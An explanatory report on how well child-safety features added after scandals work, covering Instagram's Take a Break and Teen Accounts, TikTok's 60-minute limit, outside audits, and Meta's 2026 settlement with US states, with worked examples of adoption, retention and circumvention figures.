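# How well tech companies' safety features work when they are added after public scandals

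## What reactive safety features are and how their success is measured

A reactive safety feature is a protection that a technology company adds or announces after public harm, press exposure, a lawsuit or an official inquiry, rather than at the product's launch. Most concern children and teenagers. They include teen modes (versions of a product with tighter settings for users known or judged to be under 18), dashboards for parents, content filters, time limits and age checks. Social media companies and game makers have added them for years, and AI companies now do too. According to the California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a committee hearing, the chatbot company Character.AI introduced age verification and eventually barred minors from open-ended chat only after a 14-year-old's suicide and lawsuits.

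These features can succeed by one measure and fail by another. A filter can catch everything it should but run on almost no accounts. A setting can cover every teenager on a service but still be easy to bypass with a false birthday. A feature that works on one app may lead the same teenager to switch to another app with the same risk and fewer controls.

### From scandal to revision

The usual sequence is scandal, announcement, release, outside test and revision. Instagram went through the early steps in 2021. Press stories that year, some based on documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, described how the app could affect teenagers' sleep, anxiety and feelings about their bodies. That November, attorneys general from a number of US states said they had begun an investigation (BusinessLIVE, *Instagram to nudge users to ‘take a break’ from scrolling*, 2021). Instagram announced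 a batch of protections for teenagers on 7 December, the day before its head, Adam Mosseri, was due to testify before lawmakers (Thorbecke, *Instagram rolls out features to protect young users amid mounting controversies*, 2021). Some of the features went live at once, but the tools for parents were planned for the following March, so announcement and release can be months apart.

Instagram's Teen Accounts better illustrate the later steps. Meta, which owns Instagram, announced them in September 2024, shortly before a hearing in the US House of Representatives on a child safety bill. In March 2025 an outside tester found that an adult could message a teenager who did not follow that adult, which Meta had said was impossible. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) says Meta appears to have fixed the fault afterwards. In *Public Platforms*, the media scholars Ananny and Gillespie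 call the larger pattern a "cycle of shocks and exceptions".

Timing alone doesn't prove that a scandal caused a feature. Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, counted 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The count peaked at 42 in 2021, when a British code on children's data, the Age Appropriate Design Code, took effect. Wood also notes that companies often act before a law binds them, either to argue that they can regulate themselves or to set the norm early. But the Haugen documents also came out in 2021, so either the code or the scandal could explain the peak, and for many features the two causes probably can't be separated.

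### Six types of feature

The features differ in who has to do something before they protect anyone.

- An opt-in tool is off until the user turns it on. Instagram's Take a Break reminder, part of the December 2021 batch, is one.
- A default setting is on unless someone turns it off. Private accounts for teenagers are the common case.
- A parental dashboard links a parent's account to a child's, so that the parent can see some activity, change settings or receive alerts. This is usually opt-in as well, with the extra difficulty that two people have to take part.
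- A content filter blocks or hides some kind of material, whether in search results, recommended posts, private messages or a chatbot's answers.
- An age check establishes a user's age from a stated birthday, an identity document, a facial age estimate or a prediction from behaviour. The general term is age assurance. On its own it can keep a child out of a service; otherwise it only decides which accounts get the other protections.
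- Removal of the risky function takes away the thing itself, for everyone or only for minors, as Character.AI did with open-ended chat.

The types overlap, since a filter can run by default or be an option that users must find in the settings. In practice, the most important difference is whether a protection needs anyone to act. Wood sorted the 128 changes partly on that basis and found 63 defaults, 37 tools that users or parents must activate, 21 measures that only give information and 7 that offer support, such as reporting channels.

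A follow-up by the same author covered 108 changes on 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026, this time including games and AI chatbots. Among the four large companies, tools, especially parental controls, had become the largest category. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) adds that there is little independently audited evidence of how many people use these tools or how well they work. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that these companies had already built their defaults and now put their visible effort into a category "easier to announce and harder to verify". Smaller and newer platforms still mostly added defaults. Both of Wood's counts treat a minor new menu option and a change to every teenager's account as one change each, so they measure activity but are weak evidence of protection.

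### The measures, and who can take them

The most basic test is whether a feature works as described. Outsiders can check this with a test-account audit, in which they open accounts posing as children or adults and record what the product does. Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, and its partners took Meta's list of announced features and wrote a scenario for each. They set up accounts for a teenager, a supervising parent and a person trying to reach the teenager. Then they tried each feature under ordinary use, under a teenager's attempts to evade it, and under attack from outside, recording their screens. A feature got the worst grade if it no longer existed or if a tester could get round it with less than three minutes of effort. A feature that worked but was off by default got the middle grade.

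Because of that grading, an audit's failure rate combines several different faults and depends on the pass mark. An audit of 86 features, written up for the Social Science Research Council, likewise tested both whether each one works as described and whether a child can realistically use it. A single recorded failure proves that a feature failed for that account on that day, so audits are strong evidence that a gap exists but weak evidence of how many children it affects. Fairplay concedes that scenario tests cannot show how often anyone exploits a risk in practice. It also campaigns for legislation against the companies it tests, which could bias its findings. The recordings partly address that concern, but the choice of pass mark could still be biased.

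Adoption is the share of eligible users who turn a feature on or are covered by it. The company can measure this from its own logs, but everyone else depends on what the company releases or on surveys, which tend to measure something less specific. In a 2025 Family Online Safety Institute survey cited by the California State Assembly, 47% of parents said they used screen-time controls on smartphones and 35% said they used controls on game consoles. These are shares of parents who report using some control on a type of device, so they don't show what share of children's accounts on a given app a particular feature covers.

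Retention is the share of people who keep a feature on after turning it on. It can be mistaken for adoption, which is the share who turn it on in the first place. If one teenager in a hundred turns on a reminder and nine in ten of those keep it, retention is 90%, but the reminder reaches fewer than one teenager in a hundred. When Take a Break launched, Meta's *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* (2021) reported retention of more than 90%, but BusinessLIVE noted that the company released no figure for how many people left the app when reminded.

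Circumvention can be measured as the share of attempts that succeed or as the share of teenagers who try, and neither rate can be calculated from the other. An auditor who tries ten ways past a block and succeeds with six has a success rate of 60%. Estimates of how many teenagers try come mostly from surveys. The British organisation Internet Matters, in an early study after new age-check duties took effect in the UK in July 2025, found that around a third of children reported having bypassed an age check and that more than a quarter of parents had let their child do so, according to Posos Devrani. Children may exaggerate or conceal this when surveyed. Company data is not much better, since a child who has passed as an adult looks like an adult in it.

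Displacement, where users move to another account, app or service, is even harder to measure. A company can see that a teenager has left but not where they went, so a fall in risky activity on its own service may look like success. Outside figures are often too crude to help. The California paper reports that sign-ups for virtual private networks, which mask a device's internet activity, rose 1,400% within hours of Britain's Online Safety Act taking effect. That figure comes without a starting number and doesn't separate children from adults who would rather not show identification.

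Filters need to be judged on both leak-through and over-blocking. The leak-through rate is the share of tests in which a filter lets through what it should block. Over-blocking is the refusal or hiding of harmless material because it resembles harmful material. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed holds 1,000 posts, 20 of them harmful, and that the filter hides 18 of the harmful posts and 49 harmless ones. It leaks 10% of the harmful posts and over-blocks 5% of the rest. Even at these rates, 49 of the 67 hidden posts, or 73%, are harmless, because the feed contains far more harmless posts than harmful ones. A company can always reduce leak-through by making the filter stricter, but this increases over-blocking, so neither measure is informative without the other. Outsiders can estimate both by running prepared searches or prompts, but only the company knows the mix of material that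 real users meet.

The most important measure of a safety feature is its effect on harm, but almost no one has measured it. Doing so requires comparing the same children before and after the feature is introduced, or similar children with and without it. Large repeated surveys of users could provide part of this comparison, and Meta has run one, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. A company could also withhold a new feature from a random group of accounts for a few weeks, as companies routinely do when testing other product changes, although withholding protection against a serious risk raises an ethical problem.

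Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2023), in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?*, searched five research databases and coded 40 studies of parental controls of all kinds. In the passage that the California State Assembly quotes, they report finding only one study that compared children's online experiences before and after the use of controls, and it showed no effect. Most of the other studies relied on whether parents felt satisfied. The one null result is weak evidence that controls fail, but it was nearly all the direct evidence available.

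### A simple model of coverage

Three of these measures combine into a rough estimate of how much protection a feature delivers:

share protected = share covered × share of cases in which the feature works × share not circumvented

One hypothetical safety feature is an excellent opt-in tool that few people turn on, and another is a mediocre default setting that nearly every teenager has.

| | Covered | Works | Not circumvented | Protected |
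|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in tool | 2% | 90% | 80% | about 1.4% |
| Default setting | 95% | 50% | 70% | about 33% |

The default protects about 23 times as many people as the opt-in tool, although it is worse on both measures of quality. Even if the opt-in tool never failed and nobody bypassed it, it would protect only 2% of people. At its present quality, it would need an adoption rate of about 46% to match the default. Better engineering would make more difference to the default, where raising the success rate from 50% to 80% of cases would increase the share of people protected from 33% to 53%.

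Multiplying the three factors assumes they are independent, and they probably aren't. Parents who set up a dashboard, for example, may have children who were unlikely to open a secret second account anyway. The formula would still hold if reliability were measured only among the people the feature covers, and circumvention only among those for whom it works. In practice, adoption figures come from a company, reliability figures from test accounts, and circumvention figures from a survey of children in general.

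The average can also hide how poorly a feature protects the teenagers at highest risk. Suppose a tenth of the teenagers under the default setting are at high risk, and 80% of that group get round it. The circumvention rate across all teenagers can still be 30% and the protected share 33%, while the protected share among the high-risk group is only 9.5%.

Even a correct figure for how many users a feature protects would not measure how much harm it prevents. Many of those users would never have been harmed without it, and some of the others will encounter the same stranger or material on a different app.

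### What the companies publish

Most of the figures needed to apply the model to a real feature are held by the company, and researchers who ask for them usually don't get them. Wood wrote to 50 companies for the 2024 study and received eight replies, all partial. *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (5Rights Foundation, 2026) reports that only five platforms answered in the second round and that several large ones cited a lack of resources. The European Union's Digital Services Act contains a mechanism for giving researchers access to very large platforms' data, and Posos Devrani argues that testing at scale will depend on making such access mandatory. Until then, much of the public record consists of the companies' own announcements.

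For *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features*, Ma, Geissler and colleagues (2026) collected 1,952 press releases and 376 help and safety pages from YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Meta, covering 2019 to 2024. They kept the 271 that dealt with young people, online safety and a technical feature, then followed links to reach 352 documents. Two coders extracted every description of a safety feature, reduced these to 30 standard features, and grouped the features into seven "problem areas", meaning parts of a platform where risks arise.

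The largest area was content exposure, or what young people see, with 30.7% of mentions. Interpersonal communication came second, though the paper gives its share as both 27.3% and 23.8%. The other areas were usage patterns (mostly time limits), data access, monetisation (8.4%), content creation (6.0%) and platform access (3.1%). Parental supervision was a separate layer across all seven. Platform access includes age checks, so the companies wrote least about the step that every teen mode depends on. However, the data stop at the end of 2024, and age checks have spread since then. Wood's second study found that 46 of 70 platforms used at least one age-check method.

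Ma and colleagues then looked for faults in how the companies describe their features. Some announcements left it unclear whether a feature existed yet, or where. Meta described its nudity protection for messages as "rolling out globally" and later said that it "may not be available in your location right now". Others were vague about how a feature works. TikTok wrote about a restricted mode, a system of content levels, keyword filters for parents and maturity scores without explaining how the four fit together.

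The companies made general admissions and loose claims about how well their features work. YouTube conceded that "no system is perfect and inappropriate videos can slip through", but did not say how often this happens. The researchers did not test any feature, and they left out the risk assessments and transparency reports that companies file with regulators, which may contain better numbers. They also set out to find problems and did not count how many of the 352 documents gave usable evidence, so the finding cannot be stated more precisely than "often". Two of the six authors are expert witnesses for plaintiffs suing some of these companies, which the paper discloses.

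Readers can check the examples without trusting anyone's motives, though. YouTube announced that a new classifier would detect and remove twice as many predatory comments, but gave no baseline. Doubling removals could mean that the classifier missed half as many of these comments as before, or that it went from catching 1% of them to catching 2%.

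## Break reminders and time limits on Instagram and TikTok

Hardly anyone turned on Take a Break, the reminder that Instagram launched in December 2021 and left off by default. TikTok introduced a 60-minute limit for teenagers in 2023 and turned it on by default, but their time on the app barely changed. Both results became public through lawsuits. TikTok's emerged in 2024 through a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, and Meta's in August 2026, when four US states took the company to trial in Oakland, California. Testimony from several witnesses and Meta's own documents showed how few teenagers had used Take a Break and why Instagram had left it off by default.

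### How Take a Break and Quiet Mode worked

Instagram announced Take a Break and other protections the day before its head, Adam Mosseri, testified to Congress. The Wall Street Journal had been the first newspaper to report that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, as Ortutay and Chan recount in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

Teenagers had to turn on Instagram's break reminder in the settings. Once a session passed a set length, the app prompted them to pause for ten minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. Quiet Mode, which Instagram added in 2023, silenced notifications late at night. Users had to turn this on too, but unlike the reminder, it then required no further decisions.

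Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the jury that Take a Break was "designed to fail". Ortutay (2026) reports two reasons for this in *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*. In Béjar's experience of building settings, very few users turn them on, and he compared the tool to an airbag that drivers must switch on every time they get into the car. The reminder was also easy to dismiss with a tap. Turning it on by default would solve the first problem, but users could still dismiss it just as easily.

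### What each percentage counts

Meta's launch post gave only the retention rate, which was more than 90%. At the trial, George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified about how many teenagers had used the tool. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* gives the adoption rates from internal documents shown to jurors.

| Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | Teenagers who kept the reminder on, out of those who had set it | Meta's launch post, 2021 |
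| Under 0.165% | Teenagers who turned the reminder on and then took the break, out of teenage users | Volichenko's testimony |
| About 0.2% | Take-up in a later review | Volichenko's testimony |
| 1.8% | Adoption of Take a Break | Internal Meta document |
| 8.7% | Adoption of Quiet Mode | Internal Meta document |

These figures can all be true at once because they count different acts and divide by different groups. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 teenage users, 200 set the reminder and 180 of them keep it on, so retention is 90% and adoption is 1.8%. If about 16 of those 180 take a break when the app suggests one, they make up 0.16% of the original 10,000 and roughly one in eleven of the teenagers with the reminder on.

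That last ratio assumes that the 1.8% and the 0.165% describe the same period, which may not be true. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) says only that adoption was 1.8% "at one point". Press reports also differ on what the 0.165% measures. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* gives it as the share of teenagers who enabled the tool, which is hard to reconcile with 1.8%. The narrower definition, teenagers who enabled the tool and also took the break, fits better.

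Some users never see a reminder, which explains part of the gap between having it on and taking a break. In cross-examination, Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, established that someone who opens the app many times a day for short visits would never trigger one. Such a teenager could be among the 1.8% without ever having received a prompt. This is also a weakness of the tool, since it could not prompt people who used the app heavily in this way.

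The 90% figure is also weaker evidence of satisfaction than it looks. Béjar explains low adoption by the fact that most people rarely change their settings. The same inertia could produce high retention, because someone annoyed by a reminder can swipe it away more easily than they can turn it off. Quiet Mode's 8.7% is almost five times the rate for Take a Break, so the purpose or design of an opt-in tool does seem to matter, but more than nine in ten teenagers were still left without the protection.

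Stekloff said the low figure still meant hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed. If the share was 0.2%, even 200,000 users implies about 100 million teenagers on Instagram, of whom some 99.8 million did not take up the tool. The number of users helps in judging whether the tool was worth building, while the share helps in judging whether it addressed the problem Congress was asking about.

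Stekloff also asked whether the published claim had been a sham. Volichenko, a witness for the states, said it was accurate. He added that the team had reached its goal, but that he "did not think it was an ambitious enough goal". His testimony supports Meta on the narrow question of whether the claim was accurate. However, the states argued that Meta had misled the public, and a parent who read that 90% of teenagers kept their reminders on could easily have concluded that the tool was popular. Mosseri confirmed in court that parents had no way of knowing at the time that only 1–2% of teenagers would use it, and that Meta had never disclosed the figure.

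### Why Instagram left the tools off by default

Volichenko worked on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, and one of his first tasks was to measure the use of Take a Break. His team argued that Instagram should turn it on automatically for younger teenagers, but leadership refused. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, quotes Volichenko's explanation: "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Core metrics are Meta's measures of how long and how often people use its products, and Meta earns more from advertising when people stay longer.

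He said there was a lot of fear inside the company about opt-out safety features. If one caused a large fall in use, several levels of managers would have had to explain it to their superiors. He said leadership also declined to turn Quiet Mode on by default for younger teenagers, and that the setting was hard to find in the app. When he raised the low adoption figures, his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect the company against coming lawsuits.

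This is the sworn account of one former employee, Volichenko, who left because he felt the company didn't share his values. The states subpoenaed him and did not pay him. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, supported part of his account. Fogu said he was not aware of the adoption figures but conceded that the company "knew adoption rates would be lower" without a default. Volichenko's account explains why the reminder stayed opt-in during 2022 and 2023, but it is weaker evidence of why Instagram launched it that way, because he joined the team four months after the launch.

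Instagram had made a similar choice about like counts. In 2020 it tested hiding the number of likes on posts, in an experiment called Project Daisy. Internal research had linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health in some teenagers, particularly girls. According to Platformer, the attorneys general presented evidence that Meta estimated hiding the counts would cost 1% of its advertising revenue and then declined to make the setting a default. One percent of Meta's total revenue in 2025 would be about $2 billion, although the estimate is older and covered only advertising. Meta has long maintained that the experiment's results were inconclusive. That may be a good reason not to act, but the revenue estimate suggests it was not the only one.

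If managers refused to turn on a reminder by default because they expected it to reduce use, they expected it to work, at least to some extent. But none of the court reports gives test results for a default reminder on Instagram, so the "notable negative impact" on engagement that Volichenko described may have been only a forecast.

Instagram made Take a Break a default in late 2024, as part of Teen Accounts. Mosseri told the court that this made the low early uptake "entirely moot" and that usage had significantly improved. He also objected to the focus on one tool out of many, saying there were "no silver bullets" for such problems and that Meta had to do many things that add up. Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, replied that Take a Break became a default only after the states had sued in 2023.

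Turning reminders on by default answers the objection that too few teenagers had them, at least for those whose accounts Meta recognises as belonging to teenagers. For almost three years before that, around 98% of teenagers had no reminder at all. Mosseri's remark about usage doesn't show whether teenagers now take more breaks, because a default raises the number of accounts with a reminder even if every teenager swipes it away. He said the pop-ups "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped".

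### TikTok's 60-minute limit

TikTok has tested how a default reminder affects time spent on the app. It introduced its 60-minute limit while a group of state attorneys general was investigating the app. The investigation lasted more than two years and led 14 of them to sue in October 2024. The states had agreed to keep TikTok's internal documents confidential and redacted them from their complaints. Kentucky's redactions were faulty, and reporters at Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages by copying and pasting the text. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) describe the contents of those pages in *States probed TikTok for years*.

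TikTok set the prompt to appear after 60 minutes a day by default, and parents could choose a limit between 40 minutes and two hours. In TikTok's tests, teenagers spent around 108.5 minutes a day on the app before the tool and roughly 107 minutes with it, a fall of 1.4%. The average teenager in the test still used TikTok for 47 minutes beyond the limit, which told them their time was up but didn't block them from continuing.

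If 0.165% of Instagram's teenage users each took one full ten-minute break a day and never made up the time, the average saving across all its teenage users would be about one second a day. TikTok's default time limit saved around 90 seconds a day. The default therefore saved far more time than the opt-in reminder would, but still too little for most parents to notice.

An average can hide larger effects on a few people. If one teenager in ten cut back by 15 minutes and the rest changed nothing, the average would also fall by a minute and a half. Teenagers who spend less than an hour a day on TikTok would never have seen the prompt, which also lowers the average effect. The published excerpts don't describe how TikTok chose the teenagers it tested or how long it followed them. But a company testing its own tool has little reason to understate the benefit, and according to Kentucky's complaint,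 TikTok did not revisit the issue after seeing the result.

One possible reason, according to the complaint, is that TikTok measured the tool's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". By that measure, the limit could succeed without changing anyone's habits. One project manager wrote that "our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily user numbers and retention. An executive said TikTok's "break" videos, which prompt people to stop scrolling, were "useful in a good talking point" with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

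Staff also had reason to expect that any tool relying on teenagers' self-control would have little effect. "Minors do not have executive function to control their screen time," according to one internal document, "while young adults do."

TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and pointed to default screen-time limits among the protections that TikTok had launched voluntarily. One side selected the evidence in the complaint, and quotes from individual employees do not establish what the company as a whole intended. His objection is weaker against the test result, because that is a measurement and his reported reply included no competing figure.

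TikTok's result also casts doubt on the fear inside Instagram that a default reminder would have "tanked" its numbers, to use Volichenko's word. TikTok's default prompt cut use by only 1.4%. The apps and the prompts differ, so the result may not apply to Instagram, but it suggests that a company could turn on such a reminder for every teenager without losing much business. The reminder would also do teenagers only modest good, because it would reduce their use so little.

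### What Meta agreed to in August 2026

Meta settled during the Oakland trial on 26 August, the day after Mosseri testified, with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, as Bansal and Hendrix report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Because of the settlement, no court has decided whether the 90% claim misled the public.

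Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the changes, which cover under-18s on Instagram and Facebook in the participating states and territories. The main ones are on by default:

- A limit of two hours a day across both apps together, including time on any extra accounts that Meta detects. A teenager can turn it off only with a parent's permission.
- A block between midnight and 6 a.m. on posting and on viewing the feed, Stories, Explore or Reels.
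- Muted notifications between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on school days, except for direct messages and alerts about security or safety.
- A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and further prompts when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes.
- Hidden like counts, both on teenagers' own posts and on other people's.

Direct messages stay available throughout, so that teenagers can keep in touch with friends and family.

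The 15-minute prompts are a more frequent version of Take a Break and, judging by TikTok's test, will probably do little on their own. The daily limit and the night block are much stronger because they end the session instead of suggesting that the teenager stop. To get past them, a teenager needs a parent's permission, an account that Meta mistakes for an adult's, a second account that Meta fails to detect, or a different app. How well the time limit works therefore depends heavily on Meta's age checks. Meta says it is improving its technology for finding teenagers who have given an adult birthday, but also argues that app stores should have to verify users' ages.

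The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, raised some of these problems herself. The Daily Journal reported that she was concerned about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't monitor their accounts. An absent parent may not weaken the daily limit, though, since it stays on unless a parent agrees to lift it.

Having no parent involved matters more for the settings that the agreement leaves opt-in. Teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and choose a feed that Meta's recommendation systems have not personalised, and parents can require either setting. If nobody acts, autoplay stays on and the feed stays personalised. Béjar testified that autoplay was among the features that are "inherently unsafe for teenagers". Take a Break's record suggests that few teenagers will turn autoplay off unprompted, although Meta has promised periodic reminders about the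 feed option.

The agreement also provides for an independent auditor to assess how Meta implements the features and how effective they are, which is evidence that has been missing. Assessing effectiveness is the more important task, since an auditor who checked only that a prompt appeared on time would have passed TikTok's limit. Jurors in Oakland had seen an internal document about regulation with the line "Sometimes we comply in the most minimal or literal way possible". When lawyers questioned Fogu about it, he said he did not remember whether he had written it.

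Meta will also help establish an independent research foundation and share data with it from users who consent. The data could eventually show whether spending less time on the apps improves wellbeing. However, teenagers who consent may differ from those who don't, since the heaviest users and those trying to hide a second account seem less likely to volunteer.

### The terms that depend on rivals

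Parts of the agreement change if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures. The table combines Meta's summary of the payments with Platformer's account of the product terms.

| | If rivals do not follow | If YouTube and TikTok follow |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Six hours | Nine hours |
| How long the daily limit lasts | Five years | Ten years |
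| Payment to the states | About $12.7 billion over ten years | Up to about $5.3 billion more |

Under the stricter daily limit, a teenager who splits two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook would be allowed the same total time, while one who uses only Instagram would be allowed half as much. The extra money depends on YouTube and TikTok introducing a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and making matching payments. Half of the money is tied to each company's payment.

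Meta defends these terms by arguing that when one app restricts teenagers, "they simply move to another". This is plausible, since a limit on Instagram alone could send some of the saved time to TikTok. The argument also suits Meta's interests, because Meta would otherwise lose users' attention to competitors. Its announcement does not estimate how much time moves. The argument also does not explain why the limit on Meta's own apps should end after five years if rivals refuse to adopt limits, since a teenager with no limits anywhere is no safer than one with limits on two apps.

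Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, objects to the arrangement for other reasons. Meta in effect pays state officials a bounty for imposing rules on its competitors, and Keller has found no precedent for that. The US constitution's protection of free speech bars many of the laws that states have proposed for social media, and private settlements let states get similar results without a public process or any chance for users, including teenagers, to challenge them. Keller is concerned about harm to expression, privacy and competition, and does not settle whether the measures will make children safer.

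The opposing view is that only the threat of large financial penalties has worked. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the settlement proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". Meta's handling of like counts is consistent with that view. It tested hiding them in 2020 but chose not to hide them by default. It agreed to do so six years later, when it faced penalties that the states put at roughly $200 billion.

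### What is in force

Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement and entered the judgment on 26 August 2026. She questioned whether the payments tied to rivals would ever fall due, but said she would not prolong the litigation "for a tweak". The judgment took effect on 27 August and gave Meta six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). As of early December 2026, the terms bind Meta, but its deadline for the changes is late February 2027. Any measurement of the daily limit's effect on teenagers' use will have to come after that.

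Three states are outside the agreement. Texas settled separately with Meta for $1 billion, and New Mexico has won a series of cases against the company. Florida is still suing and accused the other states of settling for "peanuts".

TikTok followed Meta by settling with one state, Alabama, on 25 September, days before a scheduled trial. It agreed to a two-hour daily limit for teenagers there, pauses after 15 minutes of use and stricter age checks, according to CNA's *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* (2026). Novak Jones (2026) puts the payment at $100 million or more, rising to $300 million if 40 other attorneys general sign similar agreements in time. Some of the wording is identical to that of Meta's agreement, but Keller calls TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" by comparison. The two-hour limit is also twice as long as the one-hour limit that Meta's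 conditions require.

None of the settlements that Keller compared on 11 November involved YouTube. Meta's obligation to keep the two-hour limit will expire in about 2031 unless both rivals adopt the same restrictions.

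## Instagram Teen Accounts and the tests of advertised safety tools

The time limits in Meta's settlement add to Teen Accounts, the teen mode that Instagram introduced in September 2024. Meta moves teenagers into it automatically, which avoids the main problem with Take a Break. Researchers tested Instagram's teen safety tools in 2025, and again in 2026 along with those of Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Most of Instagram's tools failed both times. Meta disputes the results, and much of the dispute is about what should count as a failure.

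### What Teen Accounts do

According to Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024), these protections are on from the start:

- The account is private, so the teenager has to approve new followers and nobody else can see the posts.
- Only people the teenager follows or is already connected to can send messages.
- Instagram's sensitive content control is at its strictest setting, which limits material such as fights and promotions for cosmetic procedures.
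- Only people the teenager follows can tag or mention them. A filter called Hidden Words screens offensive phrases out of comments and message requests.
- After 60 minutes in a day, a notification tells the teenager to leave the app.
- Between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., sleep mode mutes notifications.

Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen any of these settings, and they must link their account to the parent's before they can ask for it. Those aged 16 or 17 can change the settings themselves unless a parent has turned on supervision.

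Several of the protections predated Teen Accounts. According to Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Instagram began blocking private chats from unconnected adults in 2021 and that year also made accounts private by default for under-16s joining in the US. Fairplay traces the strict content setting for under-16s to the same year. The main addition in 2024 was the parental lock, and Meta also extended the private setting to under-16s who already had accounts.

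In April 2025, Meta began requiring under-16s with Teen Accounts to get a parent's permission before broadcasting live or turning off a tool that hides unwanted images in messages. It also began extending Teen Accounts to Facebook and Messenger, and by June 2025 they covered every country where Instagram operates.

At launch, Instagram required teenagers to verify their age if they tried to use an account with an adult birthday. Meta dropped this requirement in March 2025, admitting that it "didn't work as well as we'd hoped" and had locked out some parents who shared a device with their child. Meta replaced it with software that looks for accounts likely to belong to teenagers, whatever birthday they list.

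### The 97% who stay

Meta's best-known figure on Teen Accounts is that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 "have stayed in these restrictions" on Instagram. The figure comes from the company's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, where a footnote limits it to the United States.

The 97% is a retention rate, like the 90% for Take a Break, but it is more meaningful because far more teenagers start with the feature on. It is still poor evidence that they accept the settings. A 14-year-old who dislikes every setting needs a parent's permission to loosen them, and counts towards the 97% if they never ask. The choices of 16- and 17-year-olds would be better evidence, since most of them can loosen the settings alone, but Meta's figure excludes them.

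The 97% figure also can't show how many 13- to 15-year-olds have the protections, because Meta can only count those it recognises as that age. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 out of 1,000 teenagers in this age group have given an adult birthday and Meta hasn't noticed. If 97% of the other 800 stay in the restrictions, 776 teenagers are covered, or about 78% of the full group. Even if 97% of the full group had the protections, that wouldn't show whether the message block or the content filter works.

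Meta also cites a survey it commissioned from the polling company Ipsos, in which 94% of US parents said Teen Accounts are helpful for parents. Ipsos asked parents how the accounts would help families, so the survey measured what they thought of the idea rather than what happened to their children.

### How Béjar and Cybersecurity for Democracy tested Instagram

Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director who later testified in Oakland, started testing Instagram's tools in March 2025. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*, that he wanted to describe them accurately to regulators. He quickly found serious problems with most of them. He then approached Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who co-directs Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group there and at New York University. Her group worked with him on a second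 round of tests in June and July. Three campaign groups, Fairplay, the Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS, joined them in publishing the results that September.

The testers started with Meta's list of 53 tools and resources for teenagers and parents. They dropped two because testing them would have required uploading harmful material, and four because they were mainly about privacy or choosing content, which left 47. The list was a series of press releases going back more than a decade, so it included tools that no longer existed and updates to tools already listed.

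The researchers left every default setting in place on the teen test accounts. They tried the accounts right after creating them and again two weeks later. They graded tools red if they were no longer available or were easy to evade, and yellow if they worked but had a serious limit, such as being off by default or only reducing harm. Green was meant for tools with none of these limits.

| Area | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
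|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental controls | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

Of the 47 tools, 64% were ineffective or gone, 19% had limits and 17% got the top rating. Fairplay presents the 17% as the share that worked as advertised, but the tools with limits, rated yellow, were by definition also "effective as described". So 17 of the 47 tools, or 36%, did what Meta had announced. The 64% is the better figure for judging Meta's honesty, because the 17% depends on the researchers' own view of what a good tool should do.

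Some of the grading is also unclear. Fairplay says that testers could not trigger nine of the 30 tools rated red and that 20 were easy to evade, but it does not account for the remaining one. Quiet Mode and a dashboard of the user's activity were the only time tools that worked as described, so they were presumably the two rated green. But teenagers have to activate the dashboard themselves, which should have limited its rating to yellow.

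### What failed and what worked in 2025

The most serious failure let adults message teenagers who did not follow them. An adult who followed a teenager could open a private chat by commenting on the teenager's Story, a temporary post. Instagram fixed the fault by April, but the chats that testers had already started this way stayed open, and the teenager received no warning.

After the fix, adult strangers could still message teenagers who followed them. Instagram recommended such adults, including people in other countries, to the teenage test accounts. It showed a warning for some follow requests from unknown adults, but not when it recommended unknown adults itself.

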